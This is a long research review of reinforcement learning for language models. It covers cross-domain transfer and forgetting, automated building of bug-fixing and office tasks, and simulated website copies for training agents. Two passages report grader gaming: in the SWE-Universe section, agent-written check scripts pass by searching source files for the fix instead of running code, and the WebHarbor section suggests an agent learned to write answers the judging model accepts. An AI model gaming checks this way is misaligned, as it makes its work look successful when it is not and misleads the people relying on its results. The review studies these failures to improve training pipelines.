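Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a set of 92,000 gradable tasks in six domains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 tasks from each domain separately and on all 18,000 together. Scores in maths, code and science improved whichever domain the model trained on. Scores in logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) improved much less unless the model trained on those domains.

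Within a domain, transfer also depended on difficulty. Training on other domains helped with the easier maths and coding benchmarks, but much less with competition problems and hardly at all with the hardest tests. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of maths problems with a harder selection, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who moves to harder maths because the model already solves the easy problems may therefore lose some of the improvement in other domains.

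Training focused on maths can leave a model weak at logic puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths-focused model, was trained from the same base model as the final 32-billion-parameter Guru model and is the same size. It beat Guru on the AIME 2024 maths competition by 47.5% to 34.9%, but scored 0.5% to Guru's 45.2% on Zebra puzzles, which require the solver to work out who owns what from a list of clues.

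In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 tasks per domain. The logic tasks were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows gains during training, in percentage points.

| Training domain | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
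| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Both studies suggest that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out the maths a model learned in pretraining, as in the single-problem experiments, but that the model has to practise unfamiliar kinds of problem to learn them. However, neither study measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of pretraining data from other causes.

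### How much of the gain is real

The gains in that table are hard to take at face value because the model's starting score was so low. It scored about 10% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, where random guessing would score 25%. After maths training it scored 19.6%, still below chance. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 43.4% on GPQA's Diamond subset, and maths training did not change that score. Most of the 9-point gain on GPQA therefore probably came from the model learning to give its answer in a form the grader could read.

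The same problem affects the maths scores. Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 40% on MATH500 in one study and 71.6% in the other. Even within Yang and colleagues' study, the maths-trained model scored 66.3% on MATH500 in the training logs and 82.8% in the final evaluation.

Some of the transfer remains when formatting errors are counted separately. Yin and colleagues divided the mistakes on MATH500 into reasoning errors and correct solutions with badly formatted answers. The untrained model made formatting errors on only 1.8% of problems, so fixing them could add little. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%, even when the model had trained on chat prompts. The real gain in maths from training on other domains is therefore about 5 to 7 points rather than 20.

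Comparing trained models with one another also avoids the formatting problem, since all of them have practised giving answers. On Yang and colleagues' maths test, the model trained on maths scored 5.7 points higher than the one trained on logic. On the logic test, the logic-trained model scored 97.7%, and none of the others scored above 33%. It is therefore much safer to conclude that some domains need their own tasks than to estimate how much training in other domains improves maths.

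Memorised test questions could also inflate the gains. When Cheng and colleagues assembled Guru, they found tasks on which a weak model matched the reference answer more often than a strong one. These reference answers were often wrong, and the team suspects the weak model had memorised them in pretraining. If a model has also memorised answers to MATH500, training in any domain might make it better at recalling them. Exams written after the model's release avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues used AIME 2026, but their main results average it with the 2024 and 2025 exams.

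### Law, finance and medicine

The benchmarks so far mostly have short, checkable answers and reward careful step-by-step reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) included tests of legal, financial and medical knowledge. It first compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, the trained models scored 2.9 points higher in the domains they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in others.

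These averages are weak evidence because 8 of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains. Answer format is a problem here too. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, where the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score far higher than the model did before or after training.

Hu and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled experiment. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model NVIDIA used for ProRL, on 40,000 tasks from maths, code or other subjects. Maths training raised the model's maths scores by 3.1 points and also helped with code, but its average score outside maths fell by 1.8 points because it got worse at the knowledge tests. Training on the other subjects also improved its maths but made it worse at the knowledge tests. Even training on subjects like law and medicine evidently taught the model something about reasoning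 but little about the subjects themselves.

These results look less favourable than those of Huan and colleagues, and the starting models may explain much of the difference. The distilled model had already learned to write long solutions, so it had less to gain from learning to reason before it answered. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points, so maths training doesn't always lower those scores, though neither model gained much outside maths.

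### Five environments for agents

Most professional work also requires a model to use tools over many steps. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five text environments:

- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
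- In TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items from ingredients.
- In ALFWorld, it does household chores.
- In BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find and handle objects.

The paper first tested whether learning carries over between easy and hard tasks in the same environment, and found that it does. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The gain on the same test in SearchQA was smaller, from 10.4% to 21.1%, perhaps because each question needs different facts. Training on hard tasks usually gave better overall results than training on easy ones. The paper recommends training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order had the best overall score in only 5 of the 10 combinations of model and environment.

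They then trained each model in one environment and tested it in the other four. The table gives the changes for the larger model, in percentage points.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
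| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. For both, transfer was positive on average but less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment.

The clearest success was in WebShop, where training on SearchQA helped both models. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained agent searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results. But training on SearchQA made both models worse in ALFWorld. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that doesn't know the right commands learns nothing from its mistakes.

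The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent coming to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so this can't be the whole explanation. In 6 of the 20 pairs of different environments, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, because each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks. A developer couldn't use this table to predict how training in a given environment would affect a different model.

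### Interference and forgetting

Training on a second domain can also damage what a model learned from the first. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. They report that it kept most of what it had learned in the first environment and did at least as well in the second as when it trained only there. For example, when the model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score stayed at about 86%, and it reached 82.5% on TextCraft, compared with 80.9% when it trained on TextCraft alone.

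The full results are somewhat less favourable. After training in the second environment, the model's scores in the first fell by about 2 points on average, and by over 9 when SearchQA followed TextCraft. In 15 of the 20 sequences, the model also finished lower in the second environment than a model trained only there, though usually by a few points.

A second round of training can also damage skills that neither environment tests. After ALFWorld training, the model scored 72.9% on BabyAI, up from 67.0% before training. Further training on WebShop cut this to 49.7%. A developer who checks only the domains in the training set would miss this loss.

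Yang and colleagues found larger effects between academic domains. The table gives their final scores, in per cent, for the orders with the best and worst average scores and for a mixture.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain only, tested on the same domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
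| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

In the worst training order, the model trained on logic last and still did far worse at it than a model trained only on logic. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn, because no later training followed that could have made the model forget it.

Mixing the domains avoided most of the damage, and Cheng and colleagues also found that their mixed set did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. But a model can have a good average and still do worse on some problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on maths, giving each 64 attempts at the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The mixed model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found a trade-off between domains, as adding maths to a mixture of puzzles and code raised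 the average maths score from 32.1% to 49.8% but lowered the puzzle score from 55.2% to 49.7%.

Developers should consider interference when choosing tasks, because a task's learnability doesn't show whether training on it will help or harm performance in other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring this effect as well as learnability. Its method favours domains where the model is still learning and where the training updates point in a similar direction to those from other domains.

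### Skills, knowledge and interfaces

A general way of working through a problem carries over best. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on maths mainly made words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so", more likely, while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that having agents think step by step during training was crucial for keeping their performance in other domains, even when it didn't help in the training domain.

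Planning also seems to transfer, and the training environment need not look realistic. In the same study, agents trained on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained in the more realistic ALFWorld. Skills transferred better from environments that gave the agent more information and required more planning. Adding information to an environment was enough to make agents more robust in other environments, and it takes much less work than building a new one.

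There is less evidence that agents learn to check their work. Xi and colleagues had a model classify their agents' failures. In every setting, even the environments where the agents had trained, more than 10% of failures involved an agent that was confident it had finished and didn't verify the result.

Knowledge of facts and interfaces transfers poorly between domains. An agent can't deduce a point of law from practice at algebra or guess which commands a new application accepts. An agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending nearly the same query to a search engine and getting the same results, while one trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot earlier results in 4.3% of failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

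Larger models might transfer more between domains. The controlled runs described here don't show this, but they stop at 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in Hu and colleagues' comparison, gains in the training domain grew faster with model size than gains in other domains. Frontier developers also train on many more environments at once, and the experiments with RLVE suggest that this variety itself improves performance in new environments.

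Because transfer is weak, plentiful maths tasks can't make up for a lack of tasks in other domains, but a new domain may not need many. Xi and colleagues raised their larger model's score on TextCraft from 33.6% to 80.9% with only 444 training tasks. Yang and colleagues raised their model's score on logic from 21% to 98% with 5,000. These are narrow domains with simple rules, and accounting or law would surely need more. Still, a developer that already has many maths and code tasks would probably gain far more from the first few hundred tasks in a new domain than from another 100,000 in maths and code.

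## Engineering studies: producing tasks automatically

Writing tasks by hand is slow, even when a new domain needs only a few hundred, so researchers have built systems that produce them in bulk. These systems are most advanced in software, where programmers have already published millions of bug fixes and tests.

### From pull requests to tasks

To build the SWE-rebench task set, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to bug reports in Python projects. They kept only those that had been accepted, resolved a single report, changed 1 to 15 files and included tests, which left about 153,400.

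To get the projects running, a language model then read each project's setup files and wrote up to three installation recipes, which it revised when the error logs showed a failure. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. A program then ran each pull request's tests with and without the repair to check that the repair fixed the failing tests and broke no others. This left 21,336 tasks, 14% of those that reached the installation stage.

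A surviving task has a working environment and at least one solution that passes. But its tests may still reject other correct repairs, or the bug report may leave out information needed to fix the bug. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements to detect such faults. It judged the tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It judged the clarity of bug reports correctly 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer. The researchers attached the model's judgements to the tasks as labels and left filtering to users.

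### Inserting bugs into working code

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) creates tasks by breaking code in projects that already run. An agent installed 128 Python projects, and a person checked each installation. The system then broke the code in various ways, ran the project's existing tests after each change, and kept the change if at least one test that used to pass now failed. It kept about half the changes, giving 50,137 tasks. A model could then write a bug report to serve as the prompt.

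The table compares four ways of making a bug. For each one, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate 507 successful repairs. The last column gives the share of tasks the model then solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks checked by people.

| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model added a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
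| A program altered the code at random | 40.2% | 0 | 8.6% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
| A model undid an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |

The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the three best methods are about equal. Asking a model for bugs had the highest yield but produced the least useful training material. A bug made this way costs about 0.7 cents, including failed candidates, compared with 16 cents for one made by undoing a pull request. Random alterations by a program cost nothing and were about as useful as the expensive methods.

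### The larger sets of 2026

Several teams have since applied the SWE-rebench approach to far more code. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 20 programming languages. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from 6 million Python pull requests to build a set called Scale-SWE. The largest set is Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which started from 33.3 million pull requests. The table begins after each team's initial filtering.

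| Task set | Candidates after filtering | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 580,000 | 32,079 | 5.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 1 million | 100,000 | 10% |
| SWE-Universe | about 1 million | 717,122 | 76% |

SWE-Universe also has 90,571 tasks from pull requests with no linked bug report, bringing its total to 807,693. SWE-rebench V2 has about 120,000 additional tasks of this kind, with prompts that a model wrote from the pull request.

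The shares differ so much partly because the teams set different standards. The SWE-rebench V2 system worked out the installation once per repository and reused it for every task there. It ran each candidate three times and dropped any whose test results changed between runs. It also kept only candidates whose bug reports three different models all rated clear enough to work from.

In SWE-Universe, an agent had up to 100 turns per pull request to write a script that failed on the broken code and succeeded on the repaired code. It could switch between the two versions, and could write new tests if the project's own were hard to run. Letting it retry after a failed check raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a set of test cases.

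An agent can pass this before-and-after check by cheating. Some scripts only searched the source files for the text of the repair, without running any code. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model inspect every script and reject those that did this. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that passed the before-and-after check in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes over 100,000 environments in 12 languages, similarly warns that a check based only on exit codes or logs can accept an environment that never runs the intended tests.

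There is little evidence on the quality of the surviving tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions are ambiguous and that some tests don't match them. They found SWE-Universe about as good as SWE-rebench, but they relied on a model whose judgments matched human labels only 79% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had four doctoral students check 100 Scale-SWE tasks by hand, and 94 were valid. If the sample is representative, about 6,000 of the 100,000 tasks are faulty, though with a sample this small the true number could be twice that.

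Reinforcement learning on SWE-Universe raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from about 32% to 42% on a set of bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages. But the study didn't include a training run on a smaller set for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the model needed hundreds of thousands of tasks.

Zhao and colleagues compared task sets by training models to imitate successful attempts at the tasks. A model trained on Scale-SWE solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.6% for SWE-smith and 54.8% for SWE-Gym, an older set of 2,400 real tasks. SWE-smith has about twenty times as many tasks as SWE-Gym but did no better. The comparison between Scale-SWE and SWE-Gym is less clear because Scale-SWE supplied 71,000 examples to imitate, while five attempts at each SWE-Gym task could give at most 12,000.

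### Generating professional tasks

Office work has no equivalent of the pull request, which stores a problem, a solution and a test together. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had a model create the whole assignment. The model drew ideas from occupation lists, skill descriptions and real documents, then planned backwards from the finished product to the facts a worker would need. An agent then found or wrote the files containing those facts. This process produced 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations.

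One task is to choose a supplier of shipping cartons. The worker gets a three-year demand forecast and quotations from four suppliers, and must produce a spreadsheet comparing their costs. In the first version, one supplier didn't state in its quotation whether the price included freight, so the worker couldn't compare the costs fairly.

To find such gaps, a model attempts each task using only the files a worker would see, and reports anything that stops it from finishing. Another agent repairs the files, in this example by adding a freight charge of $0.15 per carton. A reviewing model checks that the repair hasn't removed the real work or given away the answer, and then a model attempts the task again. The system discards a task that still has gaps after three rounds of repair.

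In a trial with 5,000 tasks per method, planning individual facts cut the share of tasks with contradictions between files from 33% to 26%, and the repairs cut it to 5%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same DeepSeek model built the tasks, repaired them and looked for the faults. The training results are better evidence that the method produces more useful tasks. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, models trained on the original tasks reached 1245 Elo, compared with 1293 for those trained on the planned tasks and 1326 for those trained on the repaired tasks.

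Training on the full set of tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 879 to 1565 Elo. The first 5,000 tasks added 447 points, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 added only 13. In all of this training, the model learned to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.3. WorkFactory's tasks come without individual graders, and for most tasks GLM-5.3's work was checked only for obvious failures such as missing files. A developer would have to add graders before using the tasks for reinforcement learning.

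In *QUEST*, a system for training research agents (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models generate the graders as well as the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given popular search terms and browsed the web for facts. It arranged these into a rubric tree, in which broad requirements branch into small ones that a grader can check separately, and then wrote the question. For questions with factual answers, GPT-5 turned the tree into a grading program that awards partial credit. Claude also checked each tree for consistency, and the system discarded those it couldn't fix.

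For open-ended reports, a judging model scores the agent's report and a reference report written by Claude. The final score is the agent's score divided by the sum of the two. If the agent's report gets 0.6 and the reference gets 0.8, the final score is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. A final score above 0.5 means the judge scored the agent's report higher than Claude's.

Xie and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 tasks. It scored 64.6% on BrowseComp and 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of OpenAI's research agent. They also trained the model to imitate an existing research agent, so these scores don't measure how much the generated graders contributed.

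### Aiming tasks at a model's weaknesses

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) adapts existing environments to one model's weaknesses, while the systems above build tasks without regard to which model will train on them. EnvHarness can change the starting state, restrict the available actions or information, or join two tasks together. In a household task, for example, it might hide a mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search. The original grader still scores the result.

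A model studies the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness, writes a modification and tests it on new attempts. It rejects versions that are impossible or too easy. The agent uses the same model, so it isn't simply learning from a stronger one.

Huang and colleagues compared three sources of environments on SWE-bench Verified, using 300 environments from each. The agent started at 47.7% and reached 54.8% with the targeted environments, 52.1% with unmodified ones and 50.4% with ones generated by SWE-smith. A model extracted written advice from the attempts, such as to run the failing test before and after a repair, and the agent consulted it on later tasks without any change to its weights. Scores in a similar experiment varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points, about the size of the targeted environments' lead over unmodified ones. The targeted environments also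 used extra compute for diagnosis and testing, so the comparison equalized only the number of environments.

Huang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning separately, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on targeted environments instead of the original ones raised the model's success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On unfamiliar kinds, the rate fell from 89.6% to 88.8%, and in WebShop it rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. Targeting therefore looks useful for getting more out of existing environments, but these results don't show that it helps a model handle new kinds of task.

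### Cost per usable task

SWE-smith cost $1,360, or just under 3 cents per task, plus about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The $1,360 covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Including reports for all of them would raise the cost to about 5 cents per task.

DeepMath-103K cost far more, at $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours. That is about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU hours per problem, or nearly $4 in total if a GPU hour costs $2. Maths problems need no software environment, so the ease of setting one up doesn't determine the price. WorkFactory used an average of 11.7 million tokens for each task it attempted to build, nearly all of them input. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, that is a little over $1 per attempted task.

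These costs are small compared with the cost of using the tasks. When Yang and colleagues collected solutions to SWE-smith tasks from stronger models, they allowed up to $2 per attempt, forty times the cost of a task with its bug report. At that limit, a group of 16 attempts would cost $32. A developer could therefore afford to spend much more on making and checking each task if this made the attempts more informative, as Erdil and colleagues argue.

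### What automation leaves out

Automatic production has made bug-fixing tasks plentiful, but it mostly produces more tasks of the same kind. All of SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks require a change to an existing code repository. Tasks made by inserting bugs, as in SWE-smith, are even less varied. Zhao and colleagues found that SWE-smith heavily overrepresents faulty logic, while real pull requests include more mismatches between parts of a program. The median SWE-smith bug changes 5 lines, while the median repair in Scale-SWE adds 43 lines and touches 3 files. WorkFactory covers many more kinds of work, but only work that a model can describe and that ends in a digital file. People still had to invent the problems and write the code for RLVE's 400 environments.

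Difficulty is another limit, because a system that tests tasks by having a model attempt them can't easily tell a very hard task from a broken one. If it discards every task the model fails, it loses those that a stronger model could learn from. Tasks built from pull requests avoid this problem, since the original repair proves a solution exists. WorkFactory has no such proof, though its system discarded only 24 of 5,000 tasks in the trial because of unresolved faults.

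The graders are the least tested part of these pipelines. In SWE-rebench and SWE-smith, people wrote the tests, but not always with other solutions in mind. In Scale-SWE, SWE-Universe and QUEST, models wrote many or all of the graders, and other models did most of the checking. If the models all miss the same errors, more rounds of checking by those models won't reveal them.

A common reply is that a model can make and check tasks it couldn't solve, because checking is often easier than solving. Chen and colleagues relied on this for SWE-Universe. It is hard to confirm directly that a complicated project is set up correctly, but easy to run a script on the broken and repaired code and compare the results. Breaking code is also easier than repairing it. Many SWE-smith tasks came from a program making random changes to code, yet the stronger models that Yang and colleagues used succeeded in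 only 36% of their attempts at SWE-smith tasks. If making and checking tasks were always easier than solving them, models could make the training tasks for their successors.

WorkFactory partly supports this. The DeepSeek model that built its tasks scores 1427 Elo, but two of the models trained on them reached 1565 and 1612, so the tasks were good enough to train a model that outscores their builder. However, the solutions used in training came from GLM-5.3, which scores 1646. When Zeng and colleagues instead trained a model on the builder's own solutions to 30,000 of the tasks, it reached only 1248, compared with 1483 for GLM-5.3's solutions to the same tasks.

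Reinforcement learning needs a grader that still works when attempts are better than the builder's own, though it doesn't need a stronger model to supply solutions. In software and some mathematics, the builder can base the grader on a known repair, an existing test suite or a calculation that is easy to reverse. A recommendation to choose one supplier over another has no such check, and a model that can't make the choice well may not be able to grade it well either.

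## Simulated copies of workplace software

A code repository comes with its own tests and runs on almost any computer, but a customer database or an online bank runs on its owner's servers. A developer who wants an agent to practise on such a system needs either the owner's cooperation or a copy.

### Why agents practise on copies

Many live sites block agents. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a collection of website copies, reports trying two standard tests of web agents on live sites. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager were out of date because the sites had changed. *SynthAgent* (2025) adds that heavy automated traffic can trigger a site's security systems, and that copyright and privacy make it hard to release data collected there.

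A developer can't reset a live site either, so the rollouts in a group wouldn't all start from the same state. Live applications are also slow. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training takes 1 to 10 million steps, and a step in a real application often takes more than a second. At one second each, 10 million steps would take almost four months on a single machine.

Workplace tasks also tend to involve actions with real effects, such as paying an invoice or sending a message, and an agent in training makes many mistakes. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report on a start-up that simulates jobs, copies are appealing because agents can practise without touching real money or records. Grading an agent's work is also easier in a copy, because the developer can read the database directly. On someone else's site, the developer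 would have to judge success from what appears on the screen.

### One task, from start to grade

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Microsoft build copies of workplace software. People record themselves using the original, and a coding agent turns the recordings into a specification and then a working application. The application has an interface, a server program that handles requests, a database, and a script that fills the database with invented data. For the email copy, the data make up the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with a consistent set of colleagues, project threads and calendar invitations.

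Suppose a developer has copies of a customer database and a chat application, and the prompt is "Harlow Dental has moved to 14 Mill Road. Correct its record and tell the account manager." The starting state contains several hundred customers, including one called Harlow Dental Supplies. The account manager's name appears only in Harlow Dental's record.

The agent might receive a screenshot at each step and reply with a click or typed text. The developer can instead let it call functions such as "find customer" directly, which is faster but doesn't teach it to use the screen. Either way, it has to find the right customer named Harlow, change the address, save the record, note the manager's name and send her a message.

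The grader then compares the database with a snapshot from before the attempt. One address should have changed, and there should be one new message giving the right person the new address. Any other difference, such as a deleted note or a change to the wrong company, is a fault. In Awadallah and colleagues' system, a program lists the changed rows and a model judges whether they match the task. For tasks that only ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance.

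Finally, the program restores the original database for the next attempt. In *WebHarbor*, a reset takes 6.7 seconds on average and grading takes 4 seconds. For a group of 16 rollouts, the developer can start 16 identical copies at once.

Graders can also give partial credit. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the task is to order a beef burger without onions, and the grader gives 0.5 for having the burger in the basket and 0.5 for having no onions. An empty basket also scores 0.5 because it has no onions, so even a simple grader needs careful design.

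### What a copy costs

Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. At that price, two hundred copies would cost $4 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

A developer pays for a copy once and can reuse it for hundreds of tasks and for later models. The customer database above could also hold tasks about merging duplicate records or finding overdue accounts, each with its own prompt, starting data and grader. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy costs $1,000 per task, before the cost of writing the tasks. Developers can also combine copies, for example using a chat application, a browser and a code editor for a programming task in which a colleague asks for a new feature halfway through.

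Research systems build copies for far less than $20,000. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes VeriEnv, in which a coding agent copies a site from screenshots and writes tasks for it in 83.5 minutes, at a cost of $3.60. However, 39 of the 136 sites in the paper's error analysis failed to build. When four graduate students checked a sample of the working copies, search worked 81% of the time, and the graders were correct on 76% of tasks.

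The higher prices pay largely for finding and fixing such faults. In a pilot of 26 sites for *WebHarbor*, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. Coding agents often missed problems that human reviewers saw easily. Each site in the final collection went through two or three rounds of review, each taking one to two hours. Awadallah and colleagues needed three to five rounds per copy. A product like Slack takes more work because its functions affect one another. Deleting a message should also change the search results and the count of unread messages.

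### From WebArena to the systems of 2026

Researchers first built copies of software mainly to test agents. WebArena, from 2024, has 812 tasks on five self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and the code-management service GitLab. TheAgentCompany, released later that year, simulates a small software firm in which language models play the agent's colleagues. REAL, from 2025, copies 11 real websites and keeps the changes an agent makes, but the agent starts already logged in. According to *WebHarbor*, WebArena and similar test sets cover few sites and are slow to reset, which makes them awkward for training.

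The 2026 systems are larger and were designed for training. VeriEnv has 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, and WebHarbor has 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. Working with coding agents, 57 volunteers built WebHarbor over five months. About a third of its tasks require the agent to log in, and about a third change stored data.

Simulated sites vary widely in detail, which a count of sites doesn't show. CUA-Gym, another training set, has only 56 image files across its 98 sites, while WebHarbor has about 202,000 images. WebHarbor's own team reported these figures, and more images don't necessarily make training better, but a shop looks very different in the two sets to an agent that works from screenshots.

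Cao and colleagues instead built a separate miniature application for each task, with only the pages and functions the task needs and some distracting items. A small application is easier for a model to build correctly, but it serves only one task, while a shared copy can be used for hundreds. They also report that a model can build working applications for tasks it can't yet solve. The same was true of coding tasks that models made by inserting bugs.

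### Does the skill carry over to the real application?

Few published studies test this directly. The table shows four from 2026 that trained agents on copies and tested them on live sites or applications. The scores are percentages of tasks completed and are comparable only within a row.

| System | Tested on | Before | After training on copies | After training on the real thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
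| VeriEnv (Qwen3-4B) | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2 | 20.5 | – |
| Fara-1.5 (four copied sites) | The same four sites, live | 73.4 | 83.4 | – |
| GUI-Genesis | WeChat mini-apps | 36.9 | 42.3 | 40.9 |
| WebHarbor | WebVoyager | 60.2 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
| WebHarbor | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

The closest match between copy and original comes from Awadallah and colleagues, who copied Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They had GPT-5.4 complete tasks on the copies and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The model improved by 5 to 13.5 points on all four live sites, even though these had advertisements, delays and different layouts. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so the combined gain of 10 points means about 17 more tasks completed. The comparison model had only a small amount of training data, from unrelated domains, so some of the gain may come from extra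 training of any kind. Training a model on copies of four other sites would have shown how much.

Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents either on small applications inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, or on copies of them. People then judged the agents' work on 149 new tasks in the real applications. The untrained agent completed 55 tasks, the one trained on real applications 61, and the one trained on copies 63. A difference of two tasks means little, and during training a model judged success in the real applications, while code checked it in the copies. Training on copies therefore worked about as well as training on the originals, and it cut the delay per step by a factor of ten and the cost of each pass through the tasks by over $28,000.

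*WebHarbor* reports the largest gains, comparing its agent with OpenWebRL, an agent that practised on 704 live sites. Both agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same learning algorithm and reward. The WebHarbor agent trained on 123 copies of websites and scored 7 points higher on the WebVoyager benchmark, although none of the copies was of a site in that benchmark. But OpenWebRL's scores come from an earlier paper, and live sites may have changed between the two tests.

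The agent's gains on live sites are also hard to reconcile with its results on unseen WebHarbor tasks. Training raised its score by more than 20 points on live sites, but only from 29.1% to 30.0% on those tasks, as measured by the scripted graders. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 judged the agent's final answers during training and also judges WebVoyager, so the agent may have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 accepts. That can't explain its lead over the agent trained on live sites, which had the same reward, or all of its gain on Online-Mind2Web, which a different model judges.

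Live tests also barely measure the kind of work in the customer-record example. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents in *WebHarbor*, 128 only involved looking something up. Researchers can't let an experimental agent edit real accounts, so they test editing on other simulations. On WebArena, where scripts check the stored data, the starting model scored 26.1%, the agent trained on WebHarbor's copies scored 28.8%, and the agent trained on live sites scored 20.4%. Practice on live sites evidently didn't prepare an agent for changing records, while practice on copies helped slightly.

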